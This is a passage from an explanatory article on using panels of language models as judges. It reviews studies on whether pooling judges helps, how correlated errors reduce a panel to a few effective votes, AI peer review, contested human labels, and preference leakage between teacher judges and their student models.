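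*CultureConverse* (2026), which tests how well assistants handle the cultures of East and Southeast Asia, compared 11 judges and all 165 possible panels of three drawn from them with human labels. The best panels were only negligibly closer to the labels than GPT-5 mini alone. Luck should also have helped the best of 165 panels more than the best of 11 single judges.

Other results are similar. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* trailed its best member or barely matched it, and the majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges did worse than either of the two best judges alone.

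Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three current low-cost models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) mark individual criteria on nine sets of items with human labels. They compared the median of the three with the most accurate single judge among those models and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. The median never beat that judge and was significantly worse on three of the nine sets, trailing by 12.8 points on one of them.

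The published accuracies also allow a comparison with the average panel member on five of the sets. The last column uses very slightly different items from the other two.

| Items | Average member | Best member | Median of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 77.7% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 75.5% | 79.6% | 77.4% |
| LFQA (long answers) | 68.0% | 71.6% | 69.5% |
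| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 46.9% | 54.6% | 46.4% |
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 19.6% | 29.8% | 17.1% |

On the first three sets, the median was better than the average member and worse than the best. On HelpSteer2 it was about as good as the average member, and on the essays, where the judges had to match the exact grade, it was worse. All three judges graded the essays lower than the human raters did, but Gemini matched the raters about twice as often as the others. Whenever Luna and DeepSeek gave the same low grade, that grade was the median regardless of Gemini's. Part of the shortfall may come from how the researchers made the labels, since nearly half were midpoints between two grades, rounded up.

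Rao and Callison-Burch chose the most accurate judge on the same items they used for the comparison, which biases the result in its favor. A tester who had to choose in advance would sometimes pick a less accurate judge. But when Rao and Callison-Burch used more expensive models from the same three companies, the median was again not significantly more accurate than the best judge, so the judges' small size does not seem to explain the result.

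Pooling seems to help most when all the members are weak. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), where judges rated debate speeches, combining three weak judges improved the result by about 5 points, while combining strong ones had no effect. Adding a weak judge to a strong one can make the verdicts worse. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) paired GPT-5.4-mini with a weaker judge to check database queries written by a model. The two disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4-mini was right on 142 of them, so the weaker judge's vote mostly added mistakes.

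### Small panels against large judges

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) is the clearest recent test of a small panel against a large model. The majority vote of three cheap judges agreed with human graders on whether a proof passed in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 85.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Judging 200 proofs cost $32.45 with Opus and about $1 to $2 with a panel of cheap judges. But the panel's best member, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, did better alone than the panel did, at about a fifth of the panel's price, so replacing Opus did not require a panel.

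The large judges were still better at grading proofs on a finer scale. Their scores had Spearman correlations of 0.715 (Opus) and 0.704 (Gemini) with the human scores, while the correlations for individual cheap judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.68. So cheap judges may be good enough to decide whether a proof passes but still be worse than large ones at ranking proofs.

*RoPoLL* makes a weaker comparison, between panels and a trend line fitted to the errors of 13 single judges with 4 to 675 billion parameters. Three of its four three-judge panels, with 38 to 89 billion parameters in total, had lower errors than the line predicts for a single model of the same total size. This doesn't show that they beat the best single judge. *RoPoLL* also reports that a panel of 38 billion parameters beat the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, with an error of 1.18 against 1.55, but in that test the researchers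 had replaced 30 percent of every judge's scores with random extremes. The other members of a panel can often outvote a corrupted score, and a single judge has no other members to do so. The result is therefore better evidence that panels protect against corrupted scores than that they judge well.

*AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compared a panel of small judges with a panel of large ones, a comparison that was missing in 2024. One panel had five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the other had five much larger open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Four candidates answered difficult, mostly scientific tasks, and both panels marked the same answers criterion by criterion. The small panel cost about 0.2 cents per criterion and the large one 6.4 cents.

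The majorities of the two panels agreed on 84 percent of criteria on average, and most tasks received the same total score from both. Part of that stability comes from criteria that a program checked, which did not depend on either panel. The overall scores differed more for some candidates than for others:

| Candidate | Large panel | Small panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.6% | 37.3% |
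| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.1% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 12.8% | 13.2% |

The order is the same, but Gemini's lead over Claude falls from 15.5 points to 5.9. A shift of that size could easily have changed the winner of a closer contest. Looram and colleagues collected no human labels, so it's unclear which panel was more accurate.

The small panel's verdicts also depended much more on which judges were in it. Its judges split 3 to 2 on 31 percent of criteria, compared with 9 percent for the large panel, so replacing one judge could change more than three times as many verdicts.

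### Juries chosen for each item

If different judges are good at different things, a fixed panel wastes some of their ability. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, published in December 2025, Li and colleagues choose a new panel for every item from a pool of ten judges. For each judge, they train a separate program on human labels to predict whether the judge's score will be close to an expert's, using features of the text such as length, readability and topic. They then pick the judges with the highest predicted reliability and average their scores, weighted by that reliability. If three judges have predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and give scores of 1, 3 and 3, the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the result is 2.1 instead of the plain average of 2.33.

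The researchers tested the method on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents. The table shows the tau with expert scores on one of the six tasks, which was to judge whether the sources support such answers.

| Method | Tau |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights learned from labels | 0.65 |
| Panel chosen for each item | 0.68 |

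The plain average again did worse than the best judge. Most of the improvement over the plain average came from learning which judges to trust in general, and choosing judges for each item added 0.03. Choosing judges for each item mattered more elsewhere. On ASQA, a dataset for judging whether answers are complete, this method reached 0.54, compared with 0.38 for the plain average and 0.36 for fixed weights.

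The system learned, for example, that Gemini 2.0 Flash becomes unreliable on long answers, and rarely chose it to judge them. But the system needs human labels for every kind of task, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subject areas. A tester with that many labels could also use them to look for the best single judge, so the fair comparison is with 0.63 or 0.65, not 0.58.

### When weak judges are worth keeping

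Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that dropping the weakest judges from a panel can be a mistake when the goal is a reliable probability instead of just a winner. The panel's probabilities are calibrated if answer A is better in about 70 percent of the comparisons where the panel gives it a 70 percent chance of being better.

A weak judge can help a panel because its errors may be predictable. If judges err independently, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). A judge that is right 70 percent of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30 percent of the time gets −0.85. The second judge is just as informative once the panel reverses its votes. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time gets no weight. A weak judge's disagreement can also indicate that an item is difficult and that the panel should be less confident.

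Li tested this on four benchmarks with 38 to 174 judges, many of them reward models, which are trained to score answers numerically. Li used half of the labelled comparisons to set the weights and calibrate the probabilities, and the other half to test them. The measure was the average of −log q, where q is the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Benchmark | All judges | Five most accurate judges |
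|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Keeping all the judges gave better probabilities on every benchmark. Without the calibration step, though, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy, so the advice to keep every judge does not apply to a simple majority vote. The figures are also surprisingly low. A value of 0.016 on JudgeBench means the panel typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 98 percent, on a test where many strong judges had done only slightly better than guessing. It would be good to replicate the result before relying on it.

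Replacing a strong judge with a less accurate one can also sometimes improve a majority vote. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges on tests of language understanding and toxicity, and replaced one or two members with judges that ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong judges they removed had mostly made the same errors as those that stayed.

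## How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

A second judge adds little to a panel if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Replacing a strong judge with a less accurate one that makes different mistakes can therefore improve a majority vote, and a panel's verdict can rest on less evidence than the number of judges suggests.

### Condorcet's theorem

The case for large panels rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, k, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability

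P = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges out of k. If p is above one half, P rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0, so a large panel of bad judges is worse than a small one.

With p = 0.68, a majority vote is right about 76 percent of the time with three judges, about 87 percent with nine, and about 97 percent with 25.

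These figures hold only if the judges err independently, meaning that one judge's mistake on a question does not make another judge's mistake more likely. If nine judges always erred together, their majority would be right 68 percent of the time, no more often than any one of them.

### Effective votes

We can measure how much judges err together by scoring each judge 1 on an item if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation between two judges' scores is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. For example, if two judges are each wrong on 32 of 100 items and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on the same item about 10 times. If the correlation is instead 0.391, this will happen about 19 times.

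Now suppose the scores of k judges each have variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs of judges is φ. The sum of the scores has k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so the variance of their mean is

(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ].

The mean of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's:

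effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provide the equivalent of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent opinions. Adding more judges with the same average correlation, φ, cannot raise this number above 1/φ, which is about 2.56 here. The statistician Leslie Kish used the same formula in the 1960s for surveys that question people in clusters, such as households, whose members tend to give similar answers.

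The formula describes how much the share of wrong judges varies from item to item. It does not give the accuracy of the majority, which can differ between two panels with the same number of effective votes.

### Nine judges from seven families

The 0.391 figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which Guneet Kohli published in May 2026. The panel was GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. Individually, the judges were right on 64 to 72 percent of the pairs.

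The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the items. Kohli then simulated panels in which each judge made each kind of mistake at its actual rate, but independently of the other judges. The simulated panels were right about 94 percent of the time. This is higher than the 87 percent from Condorcet's formula because MNLI has three possible answers. Independent judges often split their wrong votes between the two wrong answers, so the right answer can win with four votes out of nine.

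Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI has the same task as MNLI. In AlphaNLI, a judge chooses which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations, and in RewardBench, it chooses the better of two answers to a user's request.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
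| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

RewardBench is the closest of the four to what panels usually do, and it has the fewest effective votes.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI pairs, and wrong on 9.1 percent of those. If they had been independent, about 0.02 percent of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been, but it was still a good sign, since the majority was right on only 63.1 percent of the pairs on which the judges disagreed.

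Giving some judges more weight than others recovered little of the lost accuracy. On MNLI, weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. The Dawid-Skene method infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without labels. On AlphaNLI, it closed 10.5 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, but it lowered accuracy on MNLI. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6 percent of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. Other pooling methods model the judges' dependence more fully.

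Having the judges reason step by step did not help either. It raised the average correlation to 0.456, which left 1.94 effective votes, and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent. Adding judges helped very little after the first few. Panels of three drawn from the nine averaged 1.69 effective votes, and panels of five averaged 1.96. Going from five judges to all nine added about a fifth of a vote.

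### Shared difficulty

Some overlap in errors is unavoidable because some items are harder for every judge. Kohli's simulation allowed for this by grouping items by how much the annotators disagreed about them. On MNLI, difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5 percent with a finer grouping.

However, the items people disagree about may differ from those that models find hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, estimated difficulty from the models' own results on 27,842 questions. Before adjustment for difficulty, the models' median agreement beyond chance was 0.498. After adjustment, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, or practically zero.

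The two results are compatible because Zinner's adjustment counts a question as difficult when most models answer it wrongly, whether the question is hard or the models share a blind spot. A panel's majority will be wrong in either case, so Zinner's result doesn't mean that panels have more effective votes than Kohli calculated. An organiser who wants to fix the problem needs a more capable judge for hard questions and a judge that differs from the others for shared blind spots.

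### Different families, similar mistakes

An organiser might try to find such a judge by choosing from as many developers as possible. On Kohli's panel, this would not have helped much. The errors of the two OpenAI judges had a correlation of 0.437 and those of the two Meta judges 0.435, while judges from different families had an average of 0.389. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families:

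| Pair of judges | Correlation of errors on MNLI |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.603 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 |
| Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout | 0.435 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout | 0.161 |

Correlations for cross-family pairs range from 0.161 to 0.603, so the choice of families can matter far more than whether the judges come from one family or two. The correlation was 0.109 higher within families than between them on RewardBench, and 0.047 higher on MNLI. Zinner also found that the groups of models that failed together hardly matched a grouping by developer.

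Kohli then kept only the most accurate judge from each family. These seven judges had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 for an average set of seven from the same panel. Kohli's explanation is that the best judges tend to make errors on the same hard items.

The low figure seems to come from which siblings were kept rather than from having one judge per family. Only two judges were removed, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-4o-mini was just 0.2 points less accurate than GPT-4o, and Scout contributed more independence than any other judge on the panel. Removing Scout alone lowered the number of effective votes by 0.13, and removing GPT-4o-mini alone lowered it by 0.08, while removing GPT-4o slightly raised it. Keeping the two less accurate siblings would therefore probably have given a more independent panel of seven.

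Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised this panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, the largest gain among the six removals that helped, although Gemini was about as accurate as the average member. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. When three judges on a panel of nine make the same mistake, they need only two more votes for a majority. The other five gains were between 0.5 and 0.9 points, which could easily be chance on 1,000 items.

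Removing Gemini also lowered the number of effective votes, from 2.18 to 2.14, even though it improved the verdicts. Removing Scout lowered the number most but hardly changed accuracy. So the formula is useful for measuring how redundant a panel is, but less so for deciding which judge to drop.

### Accurate models share more mistakes

Kohli's panel had only nine judges, so the overlap between the best ones might have been a coincidence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in far larger sets of models. One set had 349 models, which answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. The other had 71 models, which answered 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

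When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agreed most on wrong answers. The table gives the increases in agreement in percentage points. The last row adds the coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

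| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both models well above average in accuracy | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much for shared errors as having the same developer. On Hugging Face, shared developers and shared architectures each mattered somewhat more than accuracy. The difference may arise because the Hugging Face models are open and many are modified versions of the same few base models. In either case, an organiser who picks the top model from each leading developer avoids the errors that come from a shared developer but runs into those that accurate models have in common.

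A developer's name also does not reliably show where a model came from. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They also examined how shared errors affect a judge that marks other models' answers against its own. Suppose the judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a candidate answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the judge will mark 55 + 9 = 64 answers correct, four too many. A better candidate that is right on 90 questions, including 12 that the judge gets wrong, will instead lose marks because the judge will mark those 12 answers wrong.

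On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own developer, and underrated stronger ones. A panel of strong judges with the same wrong answers would make these errors together, and a majority vote would not remove them. The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions, and a judge given a reference answer would probably rely less on its own.

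### Replacing redundant judges

The most accurate judges may not make the best panel if they duplicate one another. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (September 2026), Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 items each from MNLI, SNLI, AlphaNLI and a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The 32 judges came from ten developers and included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3.

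They examined all 201,376 possible panels of five and all 3,365,856 possible panels of seven on each dataset. In every case, some panels were both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the five or seven most accurate judges. Diversity here means how much the judges differ in how they depart from the human labels.

Li and colleagues chose the most diverse panel that was still more accurate than the original. They found such a panel by swapping only one or two strong judges for weaker ones. On SNLI, for instance, two swaps on a panel of seven raised accuracy from 85.9 to 87.0 percent and diversity by 52 percent. Across the eight combinations of dataset and panel size, diversity rose by 25 to 56 percent.

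The gains in accuracy, between 1 and 11 items out of 1,000, are weak evidence by themselves. Li and colleagues picked each winner from thousands of candidate panels using the same items on which they then measured it, so some panels would have come out slightly ahead by luck. The gains in diversity are much larger, though the selection must have inflated them too. A more cautious reading is that an organiser could have replaced one or two redundant strong judges with much weaker ones without a clear loss of accuracy. Whether the gains would carry over to new items is unknown.

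### Why the count depends on the target

Li and colleagues also calculated the number of independent opinions in the whole panel in three ways, and got three different answers. For right and wrong verdicts, they used the same formula as Kohli. For the other two, they calculated how many randomly chosen human annotators would be needed to reproduce the full split of human opinion as well as the panel did, and how many would be needed to match the panel's diversity.

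| Dataset | Effective votes (right or wrong) | Annotators needed to match the human split as closely | Annotators needed to be as diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.97 | 2.30 | 4.24 |
| SNLI | 2.23 | 3.75 | 6.46 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.00 | 3.44 | 6.50 |
| Toxic comments | 1.68 | 1.49 | 2.84 |

In the first column, 32 recent models provided about as many effective votes as Kohli's nine older ones. A value of 1.97 for 32 judges implies an average error correlation of about 0.49 on MNLI, compared with 0.391 on Kohli's panel. The correlation may be higher partly because the 32 judges included several models from most of the developers.

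As an example of the second column, suppose people split 60, 30 and 10 percent between three labels. The squared distance between this split and one randomly chosen person's label is on average 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and for the pooled labels of m people it is 0.54/m. If all 32 judges choose the most common label, the panel's squared distance from the split is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, so the panel is worth 0.54 / 0.26, or about 2.1 people. In the first column, this item would count as no error because every judge picked the label that counts as correct.

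The third column is higher because it counts different mistakes as diversity. If one judge picks the second label and another picks the third, the first column counts both as wrong, while the third counts them as diverse because they depart from the human split in different directions. A diverse panel can still be far from the human split on average. Li and colleagues constructed a panel of four judges in which one measure of diversity rose by 14 percent while the panel's squared error rose by 25 percent.

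The first column is therefore the relevant one for an organiser who wants a majority verdict, and the second for one who wants to know how divided people would be. Adding more judges of the same kind is unlikely to raise the low numbers in either column much. Li and colleagues estimate that going from 32 judges to 64 would raise the numbers in the second column by at most about 0.12.

### Eight reviewers for 1,404 papers

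Peer review depends on independent opinions, because conferences expect one reviewer to notice what another misses. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a panel of models can provide such opinions. They had eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, and compared the models' reviews with the original human ones.

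Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers about as well as human reviewers agreed with one another. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the human reviewers. The eight reviews combined also missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that people had pointed out.

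When the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using a more varied set of models and discouraging conformity, but none both restored the reviewers' independence and improved the panel's scores.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a test in which nine models took the role of the area chair, who decides whether to accept a paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of papers when they read the AI reviews and on 5.8 percent when they read the human ones. Part of that difference is unsurprising, because the conferences had based their decisions on the same human reviews.

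In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (October 2026) found that single AI reviews of articles were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. A panel of such reviewers could still contain few independent opinions if their judgments overlap.

AI reviewers can overlap in their judgments and still give different scores. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six of them rated the same 150 papers. Claude Haiku and Sonnet gave a "weak accept" or better to only 7 and 17 percent of the papers, while the other four did so for 80 to 99 percent. Their rankings of the papers also differed considerably, with Spearman correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. By contrast, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports excessive agreement among AI reviewers, based on reviews from the ICLR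 2026 conference. Human reviewers often disagree too, so models can give noticeably different scores and still share more of their errors than people do.

Pooling seems more useful for finding problems than for scoring. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A pooled list keeps an error that only one reviewer caught, whereas a majority vote would discard it. But a pooled list also collects every reviewer's false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

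### A split among bar examiners

On some questions, experts disagree without any of them being clearly wrong. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found such a case in essays for the Thai bar exam. Three examiners and 26 language models scored the same 15 answers, each out of ten, using the same official rules and reference answers.

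All the graders gave similar marks on ten of the answers. The other five answered a question for which the rules did not specify how to mark a right conclusion reached without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave these five answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

On the three answers that best showed the examiners' disagreement, 22 of the 26 models gave average marks in or near the lenient examiners' range, so the models did not split as the examiners did. Three models averaged between the lenient examiners and the stricter third examiner. The remaining model, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33 but did not consistently mark as strictly as the third examiner. The lenient group included models of every size and price, from every developer in the study.

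If a third of all examiners were strict, 26 independent examiners would all be lenient only about once in 38,000 times. But a sample of three is too small to estimate reliably how common the strict view is. If only one examiner in twenty held it, a group of 26 would have no strict examiners about a quarter of the time. The finding also rests on three answers to a single question, so it is a striking example of models missing a minority view but doesn't measure how often they do.

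Almost any three of the 26 models would have reached the lenient verdict on this question, so the choice of models for a panel would hardly have mattered, whereas the choice of examiners would have mattered a great deal. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also point out that testers often choose judges by how well they agree with a human majority. A judge that shared the strict examiner's view would score badly on that test and would not be chosen for the panel.

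### Noisy and contested labels

The Thai essays raise a problem for every count of shared errors. These counts treat any verdict that differs from the human label as a mistake. If the label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer will appear to make the same mistake, so independent judges will look correlated.

Wrong labels could, in principle, produce Kohli's entire result. Suppose nine judges are each right on 90 percent of items with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, but 10 percent of the labels are wrong. Each judge then appears wrong on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of the items. The covariance between two judges' apparent errors is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.0576, and the variance of each is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 0.39, so the formula would give only 2.18 effective votes for these nine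 independent judges.

Every item in Kohli's data had labels from 100 people, which allows a direct check of whether contested labels explain the overlap. On the 179 MNLI pairs where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.39 on all the pairs. Contested labels therefore seem to account for some of the overlap but not most of it.

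Contested labels explain many of the cases in which all nine judges were wrong. This happened on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and 36 of those were in the third of pairs with the most disagreement among annotators. On average, 35 percent of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer.

Kohli also calculated effective votes for groups of ten human labels drawn at random from the same items. The groups had 5.8 effective votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. People face the same ambiguous items as the models, so ambiguity alone cannot explain why the models had so few. But the comparison somewhat favors people, because the correct label is whatever most of them chose, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct.

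RewardBench has fixed correct answers, but its judges make so few errors that a small number of wrong labels could greatly affect the measured correlation between those errors. If judges erred independently on 4 percent of items and 3 percent of the labels were wrong, the correlation would again be about 0.39. The easy MNLI pairs are stronger evidence.

Wrong answer keys could also exaggerate Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models. If 3 percent of a test's keys are wrong, they can account for up to 3 of every 40 apparent errors by a model that misses 40 percent of the questions, and up to 3 of every 10 by a model that misses 10 percent. Accurate models would agree on those questions because they all found the right answer. Noise in the human scores is less of a concern in the conference study, because it should affect the human reviewers' errors as well as the models'.

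The number of human labels per item affects the panel's measured diversity. Li and colleagues recalculated their diversity figures as if they had only five labels per item instead of 100. The panel's effective size fell from 4.24 to 3.35 people on MNLI and from 6.46 to 4.36 on SNLI, although the judges' answers had not changed. It fell because the random error in a small sample of labels shifts every judge's apparent error on that item in the same direction.

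References based on a single vote are the most prone to this problem. When several judges disagree with the same Chatbot Arena voter, as often happened in Han and Kim's study, the judges may share a mistake or the voter may have made an unusual choice, and it is impossible to tell which from one vote. An organiser can find out by collecting several labels for each item in a sample. The sample need not be very large, since Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilised after about 200 to 300 items.

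## What happens when judges share training with the models they judge?

A judge can share mistakes with a candidate as well as with other judges. A judge and a candidate can be related in five ways, only some of which are apparent from their brand names.

| Tie | How it could raise the candidate's scores | Do the brand names reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| One company makes both models | The company picks a favourable test, or the models share training data | Yes |
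| The judge wrote training data for the candidate | The candidate learns a style the judge likes | Only if the brand is the same |
| The judge supplied the candidate's training reward | The candidate learns whatever the judge accepts, including mistakes | Only if the brand is the same |
| Both models descend from a third, or learned from its output | They inherit the same habits and errors | Sometimes |
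| The judge wrote the questions or reference answers | The test suits the judge and models like it | No |

### Commercial interest and shared training

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result. Even if the judge comes from a competitor, the company can choose the judge, the instructions and the questions, and decide which results to publish. When Cohere proposed panels of judges, for example, its own models were among both the judges and the candidates.

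Shared training can raise a candidate's scores without anyone intending it, even when the two developers have no business connection. Replacing the judge may remove that effect, but it does little to reduce the influence of commercial interest if a company with a stake in the result picks the replacement. There seems to be little research on how often companies choose judges that favour them, perhaps because outsiders rarely see the options a company rejected.

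Judges do not always show a measurable bias towards models from their own developer. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that some judges favoured these sibling models, but Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, found no such preference. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored ten models' diagnoses of patients at a South African hospital. All three judges were also candidates, and their developers made nine of the ten models. No judge favoured its own diagnoses. The judges' rankings had Spearman correlations of at least 0.89 with one another, and Claude Opus 4.1 came last of the ten. The judges did not know which model wrote each diagnosis, and they compared it with one from medical specialists, which left less room for their own preferences.

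### Judges that wrote the training data

Developers often train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teachers acting as judges favour their students.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B separately on each of these teachers' answers, producing three students from each base model. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen that had not been trained to follow instructions, because that training might have included other models' answers. The teachers then compared the students' answers on Arena-Hard and on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0.

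The table shows the AlpacaEval results for two of the Mistral students.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student. The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. GPT-4o's student had a win rate of 55.1 percent under GPT-4o and averaged 45.95 percent under both teachers, a difference of (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95, or 19.9 percent. For Gemini's student, the difference was (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05, or 16.9 percent. The score is the mean of the two, 18.4 percent.

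A little algebra makes this number easier to interpret. Let a be one student's average win rate, and d the difference between the win rates the two teachers give it. If there are no ties,

score = d / (4a(1 − a)).

When the students are evenly matched, a is about one half and the score is about equal to d, the gap between the judges, which is 18.3 points here. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini on a panel that averages three judges' verdicts would therefore lower the win rate of GPT-4o's student by a third of that, or 6.1 points. The same gap gives a higher score when the contest is lopsided. For example, if a were 0.2, the score would be 28.6 percent.

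The next table gives the average scores over both benchmarks, including a later test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers, who also acted as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
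| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Both judges in a pair judged the same answers, so differences in quality cannot explain the high scores. The scores near zero do not show that those judges were fair, because GPT-4o and Llama may prefer the same style. Each would then favour the other's student as well as its own, and a panel containing both would give either student two favourable votes.

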